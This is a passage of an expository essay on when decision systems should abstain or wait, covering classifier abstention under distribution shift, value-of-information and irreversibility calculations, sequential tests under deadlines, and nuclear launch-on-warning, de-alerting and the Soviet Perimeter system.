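| Conformal risk control | An average loss no higher than the target | Exchangeable cases, and a limited loss that never rises with caution |
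| Learning to defer | A lower combined loss for model and person | Records of the person's decisions on similar cases, and no change in how well the person judges |

### Abstention when the data change

Distribution shift breaks all of these assumptions except those about costs. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on increasingly distorted photographs, and on tissue images for cancer detection from a different hospital system than the training images. The classifiers fell further below ideal abstention as the distortion became more severe, and also when the hospital system changed.

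In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on four sets of satellite and aerial pictures. They trained a simple classifier on each model's output for clean pictures, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels. Average accuracy was 84% on clean pictures, 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth, where cloud covered the whole picture.

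They then let each classifier decline the 10% of pictures on which it was least confident. On clean pictures, this improved accuracy on the remaining 90%. The gain shrank towards zero as the distortion increased, and a few of the most overconfident classifiers did slightly worse than if they had answered everything. Many of the errors were confident ones, so declining the least confident answers did not remove them.

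This result is partly arithmetic, because a classifier that is right only 15% of the time can reach at most 16.7% accuracy by discarding a tenth of its answers, even if all of them were wrong. Under total cloud, the classifier should decline nearly every case, but a 10% quota doesn't allow that.

But the ranking got worse too. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the gap from ideal abstention grew from 0.038 on clean pictures to 0.201 under the heaviest cloud. A rough calculation from the average accuracies suggests that a random ranking would have given gaps of about 0.15 and 0.28. Confidence therefore still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but much less than before. The distortions were artificial, and the researchers did not retrain the image models themselves; retraining might have changed the result.

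Saeed and colleagues tested whether a 10% limit on the error rate among answered cases holds when the data shift. They used two small language models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, to choose between fixed options, such as the topic of a bank customer's message. They set most of the thresholds to meet the limit with 90% confidence, using a method similar to Geifman and El-Yaniv's. They then tested each model on nine kinds of shifted data after each of three training runs, which makes 27 tests.

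| How the system decides whether to answer | Tests over the limit, smaller model | Tests over the limit, larger model | Share of cases answered (smaller, larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 | 43%, 56% |
| Conformal method: answer if only one option remains | 14 | 9 | 54%, 74% |
| Score trained to predict errors | 5 | 3 | 38%, 56% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 4 | 6 | 33%, 60% |

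The score in the third row used several measures of uncertainty and the number of options. For the smaller model, it was much more reliable than the highest probability alone. The conformal method's poor result is less surprising because the method does not directly limit the error rate among answered cases. A guarantee with 90% confidence allows for some failures even without a shift, so three violations in 27 tests are not alarming.

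Some results were much worse than the average. On two of the shifted datasets, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's most confident answers (the top 5%) were wrong. In a separate test, the researchers removed the correct option, so every answer was wrong. The full SHIFT-JEV system declined only about 40% of these cases. Both models are far weaker than the leading ones of 2026, which may be better at assigning lower confidence to their wrong answers.

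### Testing the remedies

To reduce violations, Saeed and colleagues calculated one threshold from familiar data and another from two unfamiliar datasets, then applied the stricter one to every case. This cut the violations to three for the smaller model and two for the larger one. The larger model answered 53% of cases, compared with 60% under the full system. The researchers found this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data.

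Lowering the error limit to 5% was less useful. The full system had no violations, but only because it answered none of the smaller model's cases and just 1.4% of the larger model's. A stricter threshold can't fix a bad confidence ranking. If the most confident answers are often wrong, the system has to decline nearly everything to be safe.

A system can also combine confidence with the input's distance from the training data, so that it declines novel cases as well as ambiguous ones. When Saeed and colleagues added distance to their score, total violations across three error limits rose from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one. In the two datasets used to train the score, distant inputs tended to produce errors, but this held for only some of the new datasets. Distance alone predicted errors barely better than chance.

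Srivastava and Kassetty found a similar result in the molecular study, where they also predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat, then ranked new molecules by that prediction to choose which to test in a laboratory. Of those chosen, 61.5% met the goal. Excluding the fifth with the most uncertain predictions lowered this to 59.1%. Excluding the most novel fifth gave 60.7%, not clearly different from excluding none. In 20 variations of the test, excluding novel molecules helped in three and hurt in ten.

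This is evidence against mixing distance into a confidence score, but it doesn't show that distance is useless. For a missile alarm, novelty could still be a separate reason to delay. Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing abstention on changes inside the model instead of its stated confidence, though they did not test this.

Calibrating on shifted data has the best support, provided the shift is the right one. Srivastava and Kassetty tested their predictions of fat solubility on molecules whose core structures were absent from the training data. Each prediction was a range that should have contained the true value 90% of the time. The ranges did so 84.1% of the time when their width was set using molecules with familiar core structures, and 90.4% of the time when it was set using molecules with new ones. The model and test molecules were the same, so the calibration data must have caused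 the difference.

They needed 428 labelled molecules of the new kind to do this. Calibrating on a different shift is less reliable. When Saeed and colleagues added their two unfamiliar datasets to the calibration data for the trained score, violations fell from six to three for the larger model but rose from four to five for the smaller one. A bank regularly confirms new kinds of fraud and can recalibrate on them, but a missile-warning centre has only simulated attacks to calibrate on.

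### Declining when time is short

Chow's rule assumes that *d* stays the same, but *d* rises as a deadline approaches. With *A* and *M* at 1,000 and *d* at 20, the classifier declines to decide when the probability that the alarm is real is between 0.02 and 0.98. This range narrows to 0.2 to 0.8 when *d* is 200, and disappears when *d* reaches 500. An alarm with a 10% chance of being real could therefore justify a hold at first and a dismissal a few minutes later, even if the evidence has not changed.

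A risk–coverage curve counts errors only among answered cases, so it leaves out the consequences of declining. A system that always declines has no counted errors, and SHIFT-JEV declined nearly every case at the 5% limit.

The loss from declining to decide also depends on what happens if nobody decides in time. If a missile-warning system returns "don't know" until the warheads land, the result is the same as dismissing the alarm, and the loss in a real attack is *M*. The expected loss from declining then depends on *p*, so no single value of *d* is correct for every alarm. When a bank blocks a payment, by contrast, the money stays in the account until someone decides. The delay protects the customer if the alarm is real, but if it is false, the customer may lose the house that the payment was for.

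## Calculating when waiting is worth its cost

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining to decide. A slightly more detailed model calculates that penalty from the losses the delay directly causes, the quality of the evidence gained by waiting, and the harm that a late response can still prevent.

### The cost of a hold

Suppose the decision-maker can hold once, receives one new piece of evidence, and must then either act or dismiss the alarm. Four quantities describe the hold:

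- *h* is its direct cost, such as staff time or fuel;
- *s* is the chance that the new evidence confirms the event if it is real;
- *f* is the chance that the evidence wrongly confirms a false alarm;
- *k* is the share of *M* that a correct but late response fails to save.

If the decision-maker acts only on confirmation, there are three ways to lose. The event may be real but unconfirmed, which costs *M*. It may be real and confirmed, in which case the response is right but late and costs *kM*. Or the alarm may be false and the evidence may wrongly confirm it, which costs *A*. Weighting each loss by its probability and adding the direct cost gives the expected loss from holding:

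*h* + *p*[(1 − *s*)*M* + *skM*] + (1 − *p*)*fA*.

Suppose an alarm has a 10% chance of being real, with *A* = *M* = 1,000, *h* = 1, *s* = 0.95, *f* = 0.02 and *k* = 0.05. Acting at once has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, and dismissing the alarm has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. Holding is the best choice, with an expected loss of 1 + 0.1 × (50 + 47.5) + 0.9 × 20 = 28.75.

If *k* = 1, a late response prevents no harm. Acting on confirmation would then cost 119, because it still risks responding to a false alarm. The best policy after the hold is to dismiss the alarm whatever the evidence shows, at a cost of 101. Dismissing it immediately costs 100, so the hold adds its direct cost of 1 with no benefit.

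The table shows how the best choice changes when the quantities listed in each row change and the rest keep their original values. The figure for holding assumes the best use of the new evidence, which may be to ignore it.

| Case | Act | Dismiss | Hold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.01 | 990 | 10 | 11 | Dismiss |
| *p* = 0.1 | 900 | 100 | 28.75 | Hold |
| *p* = 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 59.75 | Hold |
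| *p* = 0.9 | 100 | 900 | 90.75 | Hold |
| *p* = 0.95 | 50 | 950 | 94.6 | Act |
| *p* = 0.9, *s* = 0.9 | 100 | 900 | 133.5 | Act |
| *p* = 0.1, *k* = 1 | 900 | 100 | 101 | Dismiss |
| *p* = 0.6, *k* = 1 | 400 | 600 | 601 | Act |

With the original figures, holding is best when *p* is between about 0.023 and 0.909. Above that range, so few alarms are false that the evidence would expose few of them, and it would sometimes fail to confirm a real event. At *p* = 0.9, lowering *s* from 0.95 to 0.9 makes acting at once the better choice, but at *p* = 0.6, *s* would have to fall below about 0.37.

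The last two rows show that a useless hold doesn't favour either of the other choices. When *k* = 1, the decision goes back to the simple threshold of *A*/(*A* + *M*), which is 0.5 here.

### The value of information

The *value of information* is the expected loss from the best immediate choice minus the expected loss from choosing after seeing the evidence. At *p* = 0.1, the best immediate choice is to dismiss the alarm, which has an expected loss of 100. Perfect evidence that arrived instantly would cut the loss to zero, so its value is 100. A hold that adds more than 100 in expected losses therefore can't be worthwhile, however good the evidence.

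The evidence in the example is imperfect. Even if it were instant and free, missed events would cost 5 and wrong confirmations 18, so its value is 100 − 23 = 77. Late responses caused by the delay cost another 4.75, and the hold itself costs 1. The net gain from waiting is therefore 100 − 28.75 = 71.25.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) applies the same comparison to investments that a company cannot undo. The company should commit only when deferring the project would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

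Evidence has no value if no possible result would change the decision. Suppose acting on a false alarm is 99 times as bad as missing a real event, so *A* = 99,000 and *M* = 1,000. Confirmation raises the probability from 10% to 84%, which is still below the 99% threshold, so the decision-maker would dismiss the alarm with or without it. For the hold to be worthwhile, *f* would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. A hold before an irreversible action therefore needs to produce much stronger evidence than a hold before one that would do little harm if the alarm were false, and a few extra minutes with a mediocre sensor may have no value.

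### Why the chance to learn favours keeping options open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that people who ignore the chance to learn more later will take irreversible steps too readily. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that might destroy public forests. A planner who replaces each uncertain benefit with its average will choose the road too often, even if the planner doesn't particularly dislike risk.

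Suppose, for example, that next year preserving a piece of land will be worth either 10 or 0, with equal chances, and developing it will be worth 6. If the planner will learn nothing before then, the best plan is to develop the land and get 6, because preserving it is worth only 5 on average. If the planner will first learn what preservation is worth, they can preserve the land if the value is 10 and develop it otherwise, for an average of 8. The difference of 2 is the quasi-option value.

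Developing the land now fixes next year's benefit at 6, whatever the planner learns later. So the planner should develop now only if doing so earns over 2 more than preservation this year. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would develop for any extra benefit this year.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a general proof that, when the choice is between no development and full development, the prospect of new information can raise but not lower the value of preserving the land, and doesn't affect the value of developing it now. A planner who chooses after receiving the information can always ignore it, so on average the choice can't be worse than one made beforehand.

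Quasi-option value can be larger than the value of information. If developing the land now earns 1 more than preserving it this year, the best plan is worth 7 without the news and 8 with it, so the news is worth 1. If developing now earns 5 more, the planner develops with or without the news, so the news is worth nothing. The quasi-option value is 2 in both cases, because it measures what the planner would gain from learning, assuming they had kept the land. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes quasi-option value from the option value that Dixit and Pindyck use for investments, which is the net value of preservation once learning is taken into account.

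Fisher and Hanemann also worked through a partly hypothetical case about a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use it to develop corn that regrows each year, but only if its habitat survives. They assumed that preservation had a 25% chance of bringing any future benefit, up to a maximum of $6.82 billion. The expected future benefit was higher from development ($3.111 billion) than from preservation ($0.763 billion). But the quasi-option value was still $0.328 billion, so immediate development had to earn at least that much more than preservation in the first period.

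The value of waiting to learn more varies in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, the compensation they implicitly required to give up the chance to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. People also seem to respond to the chance to learn as the theory predicts. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996), subjects who expected more information took less irreversible positions.

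### Limits of the irreversibility result

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked whether the prospect of better information always makes people keep more options open. It does when the choice is all-or-nothing and one option is completely irreversible. It also does in a model where a planner decides how much farmland to pave for highways, if the benefits in each period depend only on how much land is farmed or paved then.

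The effect on savings is less straightforward, because someone who will soon know more about investment returns may save more or less. Money spent today is gone, which is a reason to save more until the information arrives. But someone who expects better information also expects to be better off later, which is a reason to spend more now. In Epstein's model, the person saves more if their relative risk aversion (a measure of how strongly they dislike proportional risks to their wealth) is below 1, and less if it is above 1. Similarly, a company that buys machines before it learns the price of its product, and hires workers afterwards, may buy more or fewer machines when it expects better information.

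Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the exceptions are narrower than Epstein's paper suggests. Epstein's mathematical condition guarantees the effect, but the effect can hold without it. They also define flexibility differently, so the company that buys machines is no longer an exception. They consider the two remaining exceptions special cases that are probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds that the effect holds whenever information is more valuable to someone with more flexibility.

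This dispute is mostly about choices of degree, such as how much land to pave. Launching a missile is closer to an all-or-nothing choice, where the result holds. But the result is only that the prospect of learning never makes the irreversible step *more* attractive, not that waiting is best. It also assumes that waiting keeps both options open. When *k* is close to 1, the chance to respond disappears during the hold, so delay is irreversible too.

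The result also assumes that the information arrives whether or not anyone commits. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the effect can disappear if only an irreversible commitment brings new information, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. There is no point in waiting to learn how the organisms behave in the wild if only a release would reveal it.

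### Testing the evidence as it arrives

The model allows only one piece of evidence, but a decision-maker can often collect more. In the original example, confirmation raises the probability of a real event from 10% to 84%. That is still in the range where holding is best, so a second, independent check on the same terms would be worth waiting for.

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a method for deciding when to stop. The *sequential probability ratio test* multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the readings so far and compares the result with two thresholds. If *α* is the highest acceptable chance of acting on a false alarm and *β* is the highest acceptable chance of dismissing a real event, the rule is approximately:

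- act when the combined ratio reaches (1 − *β*)/*α*;
- dismiss when it falls to *β*/(1 − *α*);
- otherwise, take another reading.

If both limits are 1%, the thresholds are 99 and 1/99. Suppose each reading is positive 75% of the time when the event is real and 25% of the time when it is not. A positive reading then multiplies the ratio by 3, and a negative one divides it by 3. Four more positives than negatives give a ratio of 81, which is below 99, and five more give 243. The test therefore stops when one kind of reading outnumbers the other by five.

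The sequential test takes about ten readings on average and makes an error 0.4% of the time. A test with a fixed number of readings would need 25 to do as well. The sequential test is faster because it stops early when the evidence is clear. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer readings on average, whether the event is real or not.

Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated the saving for a continuous stream of noisy data. When the two error limits are equal, the sequential test cuts the average time by 36% to 75%. The saving is 51% if both limits are 5%, and 58% if both are 1%. It approaches 75% only at extremely low error rates, and a 70% saving requires both limits to be about two in ten million.

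In most alarm systems the two error limits would differ, and the time saved would then depend on whether the event is real. Suppose the limit is one in a million for acting on a false alarm and 10% for missing a real event. By the formulas of Doerks and colleagues, the test takes about 33% less time if the event is real and 87% less if the alarm is false. With some unequal limits, the saving in the slower case almost disappears. The average saving would still be large because most alarms about rare events are false, but in this example the saving is smaller during a real attack, when time matters most.

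Another weakness of the test is that its thresholds control error rates without accounting for the base rate. A ratio of 243 raises a 10% probability to 96%, but raises the odds of 1 to 7,800 in the missile-warning example to only about 1 to 32. For such rare events, *α* must be far lower than 1%. The test also assumes independent readings, so it would count five positives from one faulty chip as five pieces of evidence.

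### How a deadline changes the thresholds

Wald's test can go on indefinitely, but a decision-maker facing a deadline has to accept weaker evidence as time runs out. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, studied deadlines that may be uncertain. In their model, each moment of delay carries a penalty, and missing the deadline carries a further one. They proved that for a large class of deadlines, the thresholds for the two decisions move towards each other over time and eventually meet.

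In the previous example, let *A* = *M* = 1,000, let each reading cost 1, and suppose that a response stays fully effective through the last reading but must come immediately after it. The decision-maker can calculate the thresholds backwards from the end. With no readings left, the decision-maker acts if *p* is above 50%. With one left, another reading is worthwhile only if it could move *p* across 50%, and so on.

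| Readings left | Take another reading if *p* is between |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9% and 96.1% |
| 2 | 10.2% and 89.8% |
| 1 | 25.1% and 74.9% |
| 0 | Never: act above 50%, dismiss below |

The range narrows because the remaining readings can move *p* less when fewer are left. With one left, even a positive reading would raise a probability of 15% only to about 35%. The range also narrows under Chow's rule when the penalty for declining rises, but here the penalty for each reading stays the same.

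The thresholds do not always converge like this. *Opportunistic Detection Rules* (Zhang, Moustakides and Poor, 2016) considers a system that can act early but can dismiss an alarm only after the last reading. The model penalizes delay only if the event is real. At the last reading, the threshold is the ordinary one, based on the prior and the penalties for error. Before that, it depends on how large those penalties are compared with the penalty for delay.

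One example allows up to 50 readings, each adding a loss of 1 if the event is real. When either error carries a loss of 20, the system should demand stronger evidence early on, because some delay is acceptable to avoid a hasty mistake. When either error carries a loss of only 2, it should act on weaker evidence early on, because a long delay could easily do more harm than the mistake. The evidence required for action can therefore fall or rise as a deadline approaches.

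The deadline may also depend on whether the event is real, since a false alarm about missiles leaves unlimited time. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem in hiring. An employer watches a candidate's interview and tries to make an offer before someone else does, and strong candidates tend to be taken sooner. If watching costs nothing, the employer gains nothing by rejecting a candidate early, apart from trivial cases such as a candidate who is certainly bad.

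By the same reasoning, someone who loses nothing by monitoring an alarm has no reason to dismiss it before the deadline. They only need to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act now. But most holds cause some loss, and when the loss grows as the hold continues, the decision-maker also needs a threshold for dismissing the alarm.

### Objections to the calculation

Nobody knows *p*, *s*, *f* or *k* exactly for a catastrophe that has never happened, but the decision can be fairly insensitive to them. With *p* = 0.1 and the other original values, holding remains better than dismissing if *s* alone changes to anything above 20%, *f* alone to anything below 9.9%, or *k* alone to anything below 80%. Someone who knew only that the true values were comfortably within these limits could still choose correctly.

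That reassurance applies only to one error at a time. If *s* is 0.6, *f* is 0.05 and *k* is 0.4, each is well within its limit, but acting on confirmation after a hold costs 110, more than dismissing the alarm. Faults that affect both sensors are a particular danger. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that also makes the second sensor falsely confirm it, *f* is at least 0.1, which alone makes the hold slightly worse than dismissal. According to the OECD chapter, waiting may also improve estimates of the probabilities themselves. That happens in climate science over decades, but a commander is unlikely to learn a sensor's error rate in ten minutes.

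Expected losses can still be compared when both errors are catastrophic. If *A* and *M* are both a million instead of a thousand, the range in which holding is best barely changes, from 2.3–90.9% to 2.2–91.0%. The direct loss from holding becomes negligible, but the losses from bad evidence and late responses grow along with *A* and *M*.

Someone who won't put a number on either catastrophe can compare probabilities instead, if they consider the two equally bad. In the original example, the chance of one catastrophe or the other is 90% if the AI acts, 10% if it dismisses the alarm and about 2.8% if it holds. If they consider one catastrophe worse but can't say by how much, comparing probabilities may not settle the choice. The calculation then shows only what they would have to believe to justify each option.

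A hold can also cause the disaster it is meant to prevent, for example if an enemy responds to an alert by attacking. Let *r* be the chance that a hold provokes a real event when the alarm is false, and suppose this event would be as bad as a missed one. This adds (1 − *p*)*rM* to the expected loss from holding. In the original example, holding is worse than dismissing if *r* exceeds about 7.9%.

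The limit is much stricter for rare events. If the odds that the event is real are 1 to 7,800, then a hold with more than a 1 in 7,800 chance of provoking it is worse than dismissing the alarm, even if the hold has no other drawback and yields perfect evidence. Most of these alarms are false, so even a tiny risk of provocation can add up to more harm than the hold prevents. Checking another sensor privately is therefore much safer than issuing a visible alert.

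Finally, people may use delay to avoid responsibility for a decision. Frazier and Yu's result assumes that the penalty for missing the deadline is at least half the penalty for a wrong decision, which is the expected penalty for a blind guess when both errors are equally bad. If it is smaller, the best policy may be to let the time run out, and the range in which the decision-maker keeps waiting can widen as the deadline approaches. An official who would be blamed for a wrong decision but not for a late one has the same incentive to wait. The remedy is to treat a missed deadline as the outcome it produces in practice, such as a dismissed attack.

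International agreements have tried to address a similar problem in environmental policy. Under the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000). The principle does not specify how much evidence is enough, and Gollier, Jullien and Treich argue that existing theory does not offer very satisfactory rules for managing risks while information is still arriving.

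For a single alarm, the calculation can at least show when another hold is no longer justified. If the evidence in the original example fails to confirm the event, the probability that it is real falls from 10% to about 0.6%. Dismissing the alarm then has an expected loss of 5.6, while a second hold on the same terms would bring a loss of at least 6.6, so the decision-maker should dismiss the alarm even though it could still be real.

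## Making time before a nuclear response

In the calculation above, a hold loses its value once a late response can no longer prevent any harm. For a government that believes missiles are on their way, the flight time sets that limit only if the attack would destroy its means of responding. Governments can therefore gain time by choosing where they keep their weapons, how ready the weapons are and what orders leaders can give in advance.

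### From launch to impact

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) describes how the United States would detect a Soviet attack. Satellites would see the missiles' hot exhaust shortly after launch. Radars would pick up submarine missiles 2 to 5 minutes after launch and land-based missiles within 10 minutes. Officers would then assess the attack, and the president would have to choose a response before the warheads arrived. Land-based missiles would take 25 to 30 minutes to arrive. Submarine missiles would take about 9 to 12 minutes, though some could reach bomber bases in as little as 4.

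Leaders get only part of the 30 minutes to decide. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) write in *Prove It Before You Use It* that US planners allowed at least five minutes to carry out a launch order. That leaves at most 25 minutes to detect the attack, assess it, reach the president and decide.

The table shows how many minutes might remain for the decision itself, with a best guess, then pessimistic and optimistic estimates. Barrett and colleagues took the figures from *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986).

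| Apparent attack | If one type of sensor is enough | If two types must agree |
|---|---|---|
| On the US, from land | 20.25 (15–25.5) | 15.25 (8–22.5) |
| On the US, from submarines | 3.25 (0–5.5) | 0 (0–2.5) |
| On Russia, from land | 16 (9–23) | 11 (2–20) |
| On Russia, from submarines | 0 (0–1) | 0 (0–1) |

Waiting for a second type of sensor uses up about five minutes of the time American leaders have when the missiles seem to come from land, and all of it when they seem to come from a submarine. Russian leaders have practically no time, with or without the wait.

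### Launch policies

*Launch on warning* means firing nuclear weapons on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has exploded. Analysts often use the term more narrowly, for firing on evidence from one type of sensor, and use *launch under attack* when evidence from two types is required. The alternative to both is to wait for a detonation before firing.

Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four policies: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. For each policy, they proposed a way to calculate the probability of an accidental nuclear strike and the probability of being unable to respond because the warning and command system has failed or the attack has destroyed part of the forces. A country that launches before impact accepts a higher risk of an accidental strike to reduce the risk of being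 unable to respond. The comparison depends heavily on which forces would survive an attack, and they called their analysis of that "very crude".

In the earlier missile-warning example, the policies differ greatly in how often they would lead to a mistaken launch. With 78 false alarms a year, leaders who always fired on one sensor's evidence would start a war within a week, on average. If they waited for an independent second sensor that wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 1,000, they would fire by mistake about once in 13 years. If one false alarm in 100 also had a cause that fooled both sensors, they would fire by mistake about every 14 months. Leaders who waited for a detonation would never fire because of a faulty sensor, though they might blame the wrong country for an explosion. Real leaders would not fire every time the rule allowed it, but the early-launch policies depend heavily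 on that restraint to prevent a mistaken launch.

An early launch does not stop the incoming warheads, so the loss from waiting, *M*, covers only the retaliation that waiting would make impossible and any deterrence that depends on it. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of US missiles in silos would probably survive a first strike. They also cite an analysis which found that the United States would have more warheads per remaining target than before the attack, partly because many Russian silos would be empty. If these findings are right, *M* is tiny compared with the loss from starting a nuclear war by mistake, and an early launch would require near-certainty that the attack is real.

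### How often a false alarm might outlast the deadline

Wallace and colleagues studied major crises, when leaders might already expect an attack. They argued that leaders would have almost no time to distinguish a false alarm from a real attack unless their country adopted launch on warning, which both superpowers seemed to expect to do. Using NORAD's false-alarm data, they estimated that about half of all lengthy crises would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger a nuclear attack.

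Barrett and colleagues use a formula to estimate how many false alarms would remain unexplained when the time to respond runs out. If officers need *y* minutes on average to explain a false alarm, the share still unexplained after *w* minutes is *e*<sup>−*w*/*y*</sup>. Their central estimate of *y* is 3.5 minutes. With one type of sensor, about 0.3% of false alarms would outlast the 20.25 minutes available for an apparent attack on the United States launched from land, but about 40% would outlast the 3.25 minutes available for one launched from submarines. The shape of this curve is an assumption, which they suggest checking against data.

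The 50% estimate is the probability of a dangerous alarm, after which a leader could still decide not to fire. Marsh made a similar objection to an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey, in which retaliation followed automatically if an alarm lasted too long. Marsh also objected that they counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. The number of conferences had risen partly because the sensors were more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles and the rules for calling a conference had changed.

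The objection about automatic retaliation is convincing, but the one about counting is less so, because a real missile test can also look like an attack, as the Soviet training launch of March 1980 did. Marsh concluded that accidental war was not very probable if two types of sensor had to agree, but significantly more likely if one was enough.

Barrett and colleagues extended this work to estimate a yearly risk. They assumed that both countries require two types of sensor in calm periods and one in a crisis. They took one crisis every 50 years as the most likely rate, with each crisis lasting 13 to 30 days, and used American false alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 for both countries. In their preprint, the median estimate of the chance that either country would launch by mistake was 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. The median fell to 0.3% when they assumed that leaders would never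 launch on a false alarm outside a crisis.

They then tested two ways of reducing the risk. In the first, a country keeps its missile submarines so far from the other country's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. In the second, a country lowers its alert level half the time.

| Measure | Neither country | One country | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines kept far away | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
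| Lowered alert half the time | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Submarines kept far away, if leaders launch only in a crisis | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Lowered alert half the time, if leaders launch only in a crisis | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Moving submarines helps so much because it allows more time to resolve false alarms before the deadline. Under the formula, if every apparent attack on the United States left 20.25 minutes for a decision instead of 3.25, the share of false alarms that outlast the deadline would fall from 40% to 0.3%. The result for lowered alert is less informative, because the model assumes that a country on lowered alert never launches in response to a false alarm. Keeping a country on lowered alert half the time must therefore roughly halve its contribution to the risk.

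The totals are much less reliable than the comparisons because they depend on how likely leaders are to launch on a serious false alarm, and there is almost no evidence about that. By the paper's calculation, 37 years without such a war would be strong evidence only against models whose best estimate is above 8% a year. The paper recommends giving more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single figure.

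### Forces that can wait

Bombers are the clearest example of a nuclear force that can respond to a doubtful alarm and then turn back. Marsh notes that the head of SAC could order them into the air to save them from incoming missiles. The crews could return if the alarm proved false, but an opponent might think the bombers were on their way to attack. In the plan Falcone and colleagues favour, the president could keep bombers on the ground when an alarm is doubtful, to limit the risk of escalation, and send them up when an attack seems more likely.

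An airborne command post protects the ability to give orders, and it can land again. A plane that takes off only after an alarm would probably worry an opponent more than a routine flight would. In 1985, Strategic Air Command kept a command post in the air at all times, so its presence there was no sign that anything had changed.

Missile submarines can wait longest, because an enemy has to find them before it can destroy them. A country whose submarines are safely at sea can retaliate hours after an attack, and it does not have to do anything visible when an alarm sounds. But submarines that patrol near the other side's coast shorten its decision time. Pulling them back gives the opponent more time to decide, which also benefits the country that pulls them back, because it would be the target of the opponent's mistaken launch.

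A government that pulls its submarines back can send them forward again, so the opponent has to believe they have stayed away. Barrett and colleagues say the two sides would need a way to verify locations, which is awkward for vessels that survive by hiding. One side might also exploit the other's trust to launch a surprise attack from close range.

Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, suggests ways to give an opponent better evidence as well as more time. In November 2015, Russia had only one working early-warning satellite. Barrett proposed that the United States consider keeping its submarines in areas that Russian satellites could watch, once Russia had enough of them. He also proposed that it consider letting Russia put launch sensors at or near American missile silos. If those sensors detected no launch, that would help Russian officers recognise a false alarm about a land-based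 attack. The sensors would be less useful if the officers suspected tampering, and they would not help with a false alarm about a submarine attack.

### Lowering the alert level

*De-alerting* means making weapons slower to launch, so that nobody can fire them within minutes of an alarm. A government can restore them to alert, and the time this takes provides the protection.

Visibly lowering the alert level of nuclear forces reassures an opponent but may also show it when to attack. The nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig proposed taking forces on and off alert secretly, so that "the attacker could never determine the right moment for his attack." Secret de-alerting prevents mistaken launches by the country that does it, but it cannot reassure an opponent who has to assume that every missile is ready. It also becomes dangerous if one side learns to detect the other's alert level first.

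In a crisis, two sides that had taken their missiles off alert could race to put them back on. Each would have a reason to finish first, because it could then attack while the other was still unable to launch its missiles. Even if one side restored its missiles only for defense, it would look like it was preparing to attack. Submarines at sea reduce the advantage of finishing first, since they could still retaliate.

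Barrett and colleagues say a major reason governments have not adopted many of these measures is that alert levels are hard to verify and re-alerting is hard to detect. Negotiating such checks may now be harder because New START, the last nuclear arms pact between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

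### Arranging retaliation in advance

Leaders may launch early because they fear that an attack will kill them before they can give an order. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union addressed this fear with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a system that would allow retaliation without an order from national leaders. Western analysts disagree about how much of it the Soviet Union put into use.

In Barrett's account, Perimeter would normally be off, and leaders would turn it on in a crisis. Its sensors monitor for signs of a nuclear explosion, such as light, radioactivity, seismic shocks and changes in air pressure. If they detect an explosion and the links to national leaders have failed, an officer in a bunker can decide whether to launch.

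The Soviet Perimeter system might make a mistaken launch on warning less likely. Generals who trusted it could wait out a doubtful alarm, confident that their country would retaliate even if its leaders died. Leaders can switch Perimeter off again, but they cannot undo a launch. Because the system was secret, it did little to deter the United States, and it may have served mainly to reassure the generals.

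Perimeter's two conditions can also have the same cause. A terrorist's nuclear bomb near Moscow could set off the sensors and cut the links at once, leaving the officer with apparently consistent evidence of an American attack. A meteor might also resemble a nuclear explosion. About eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT, and in 1990 US satellites recorded one over the Pacific as a possible nuclear event. To cause a false alarm, a meteor would have to explode near Moscow at about the same time as communications failed, which is very unlikely unless the explosion caused the failure.

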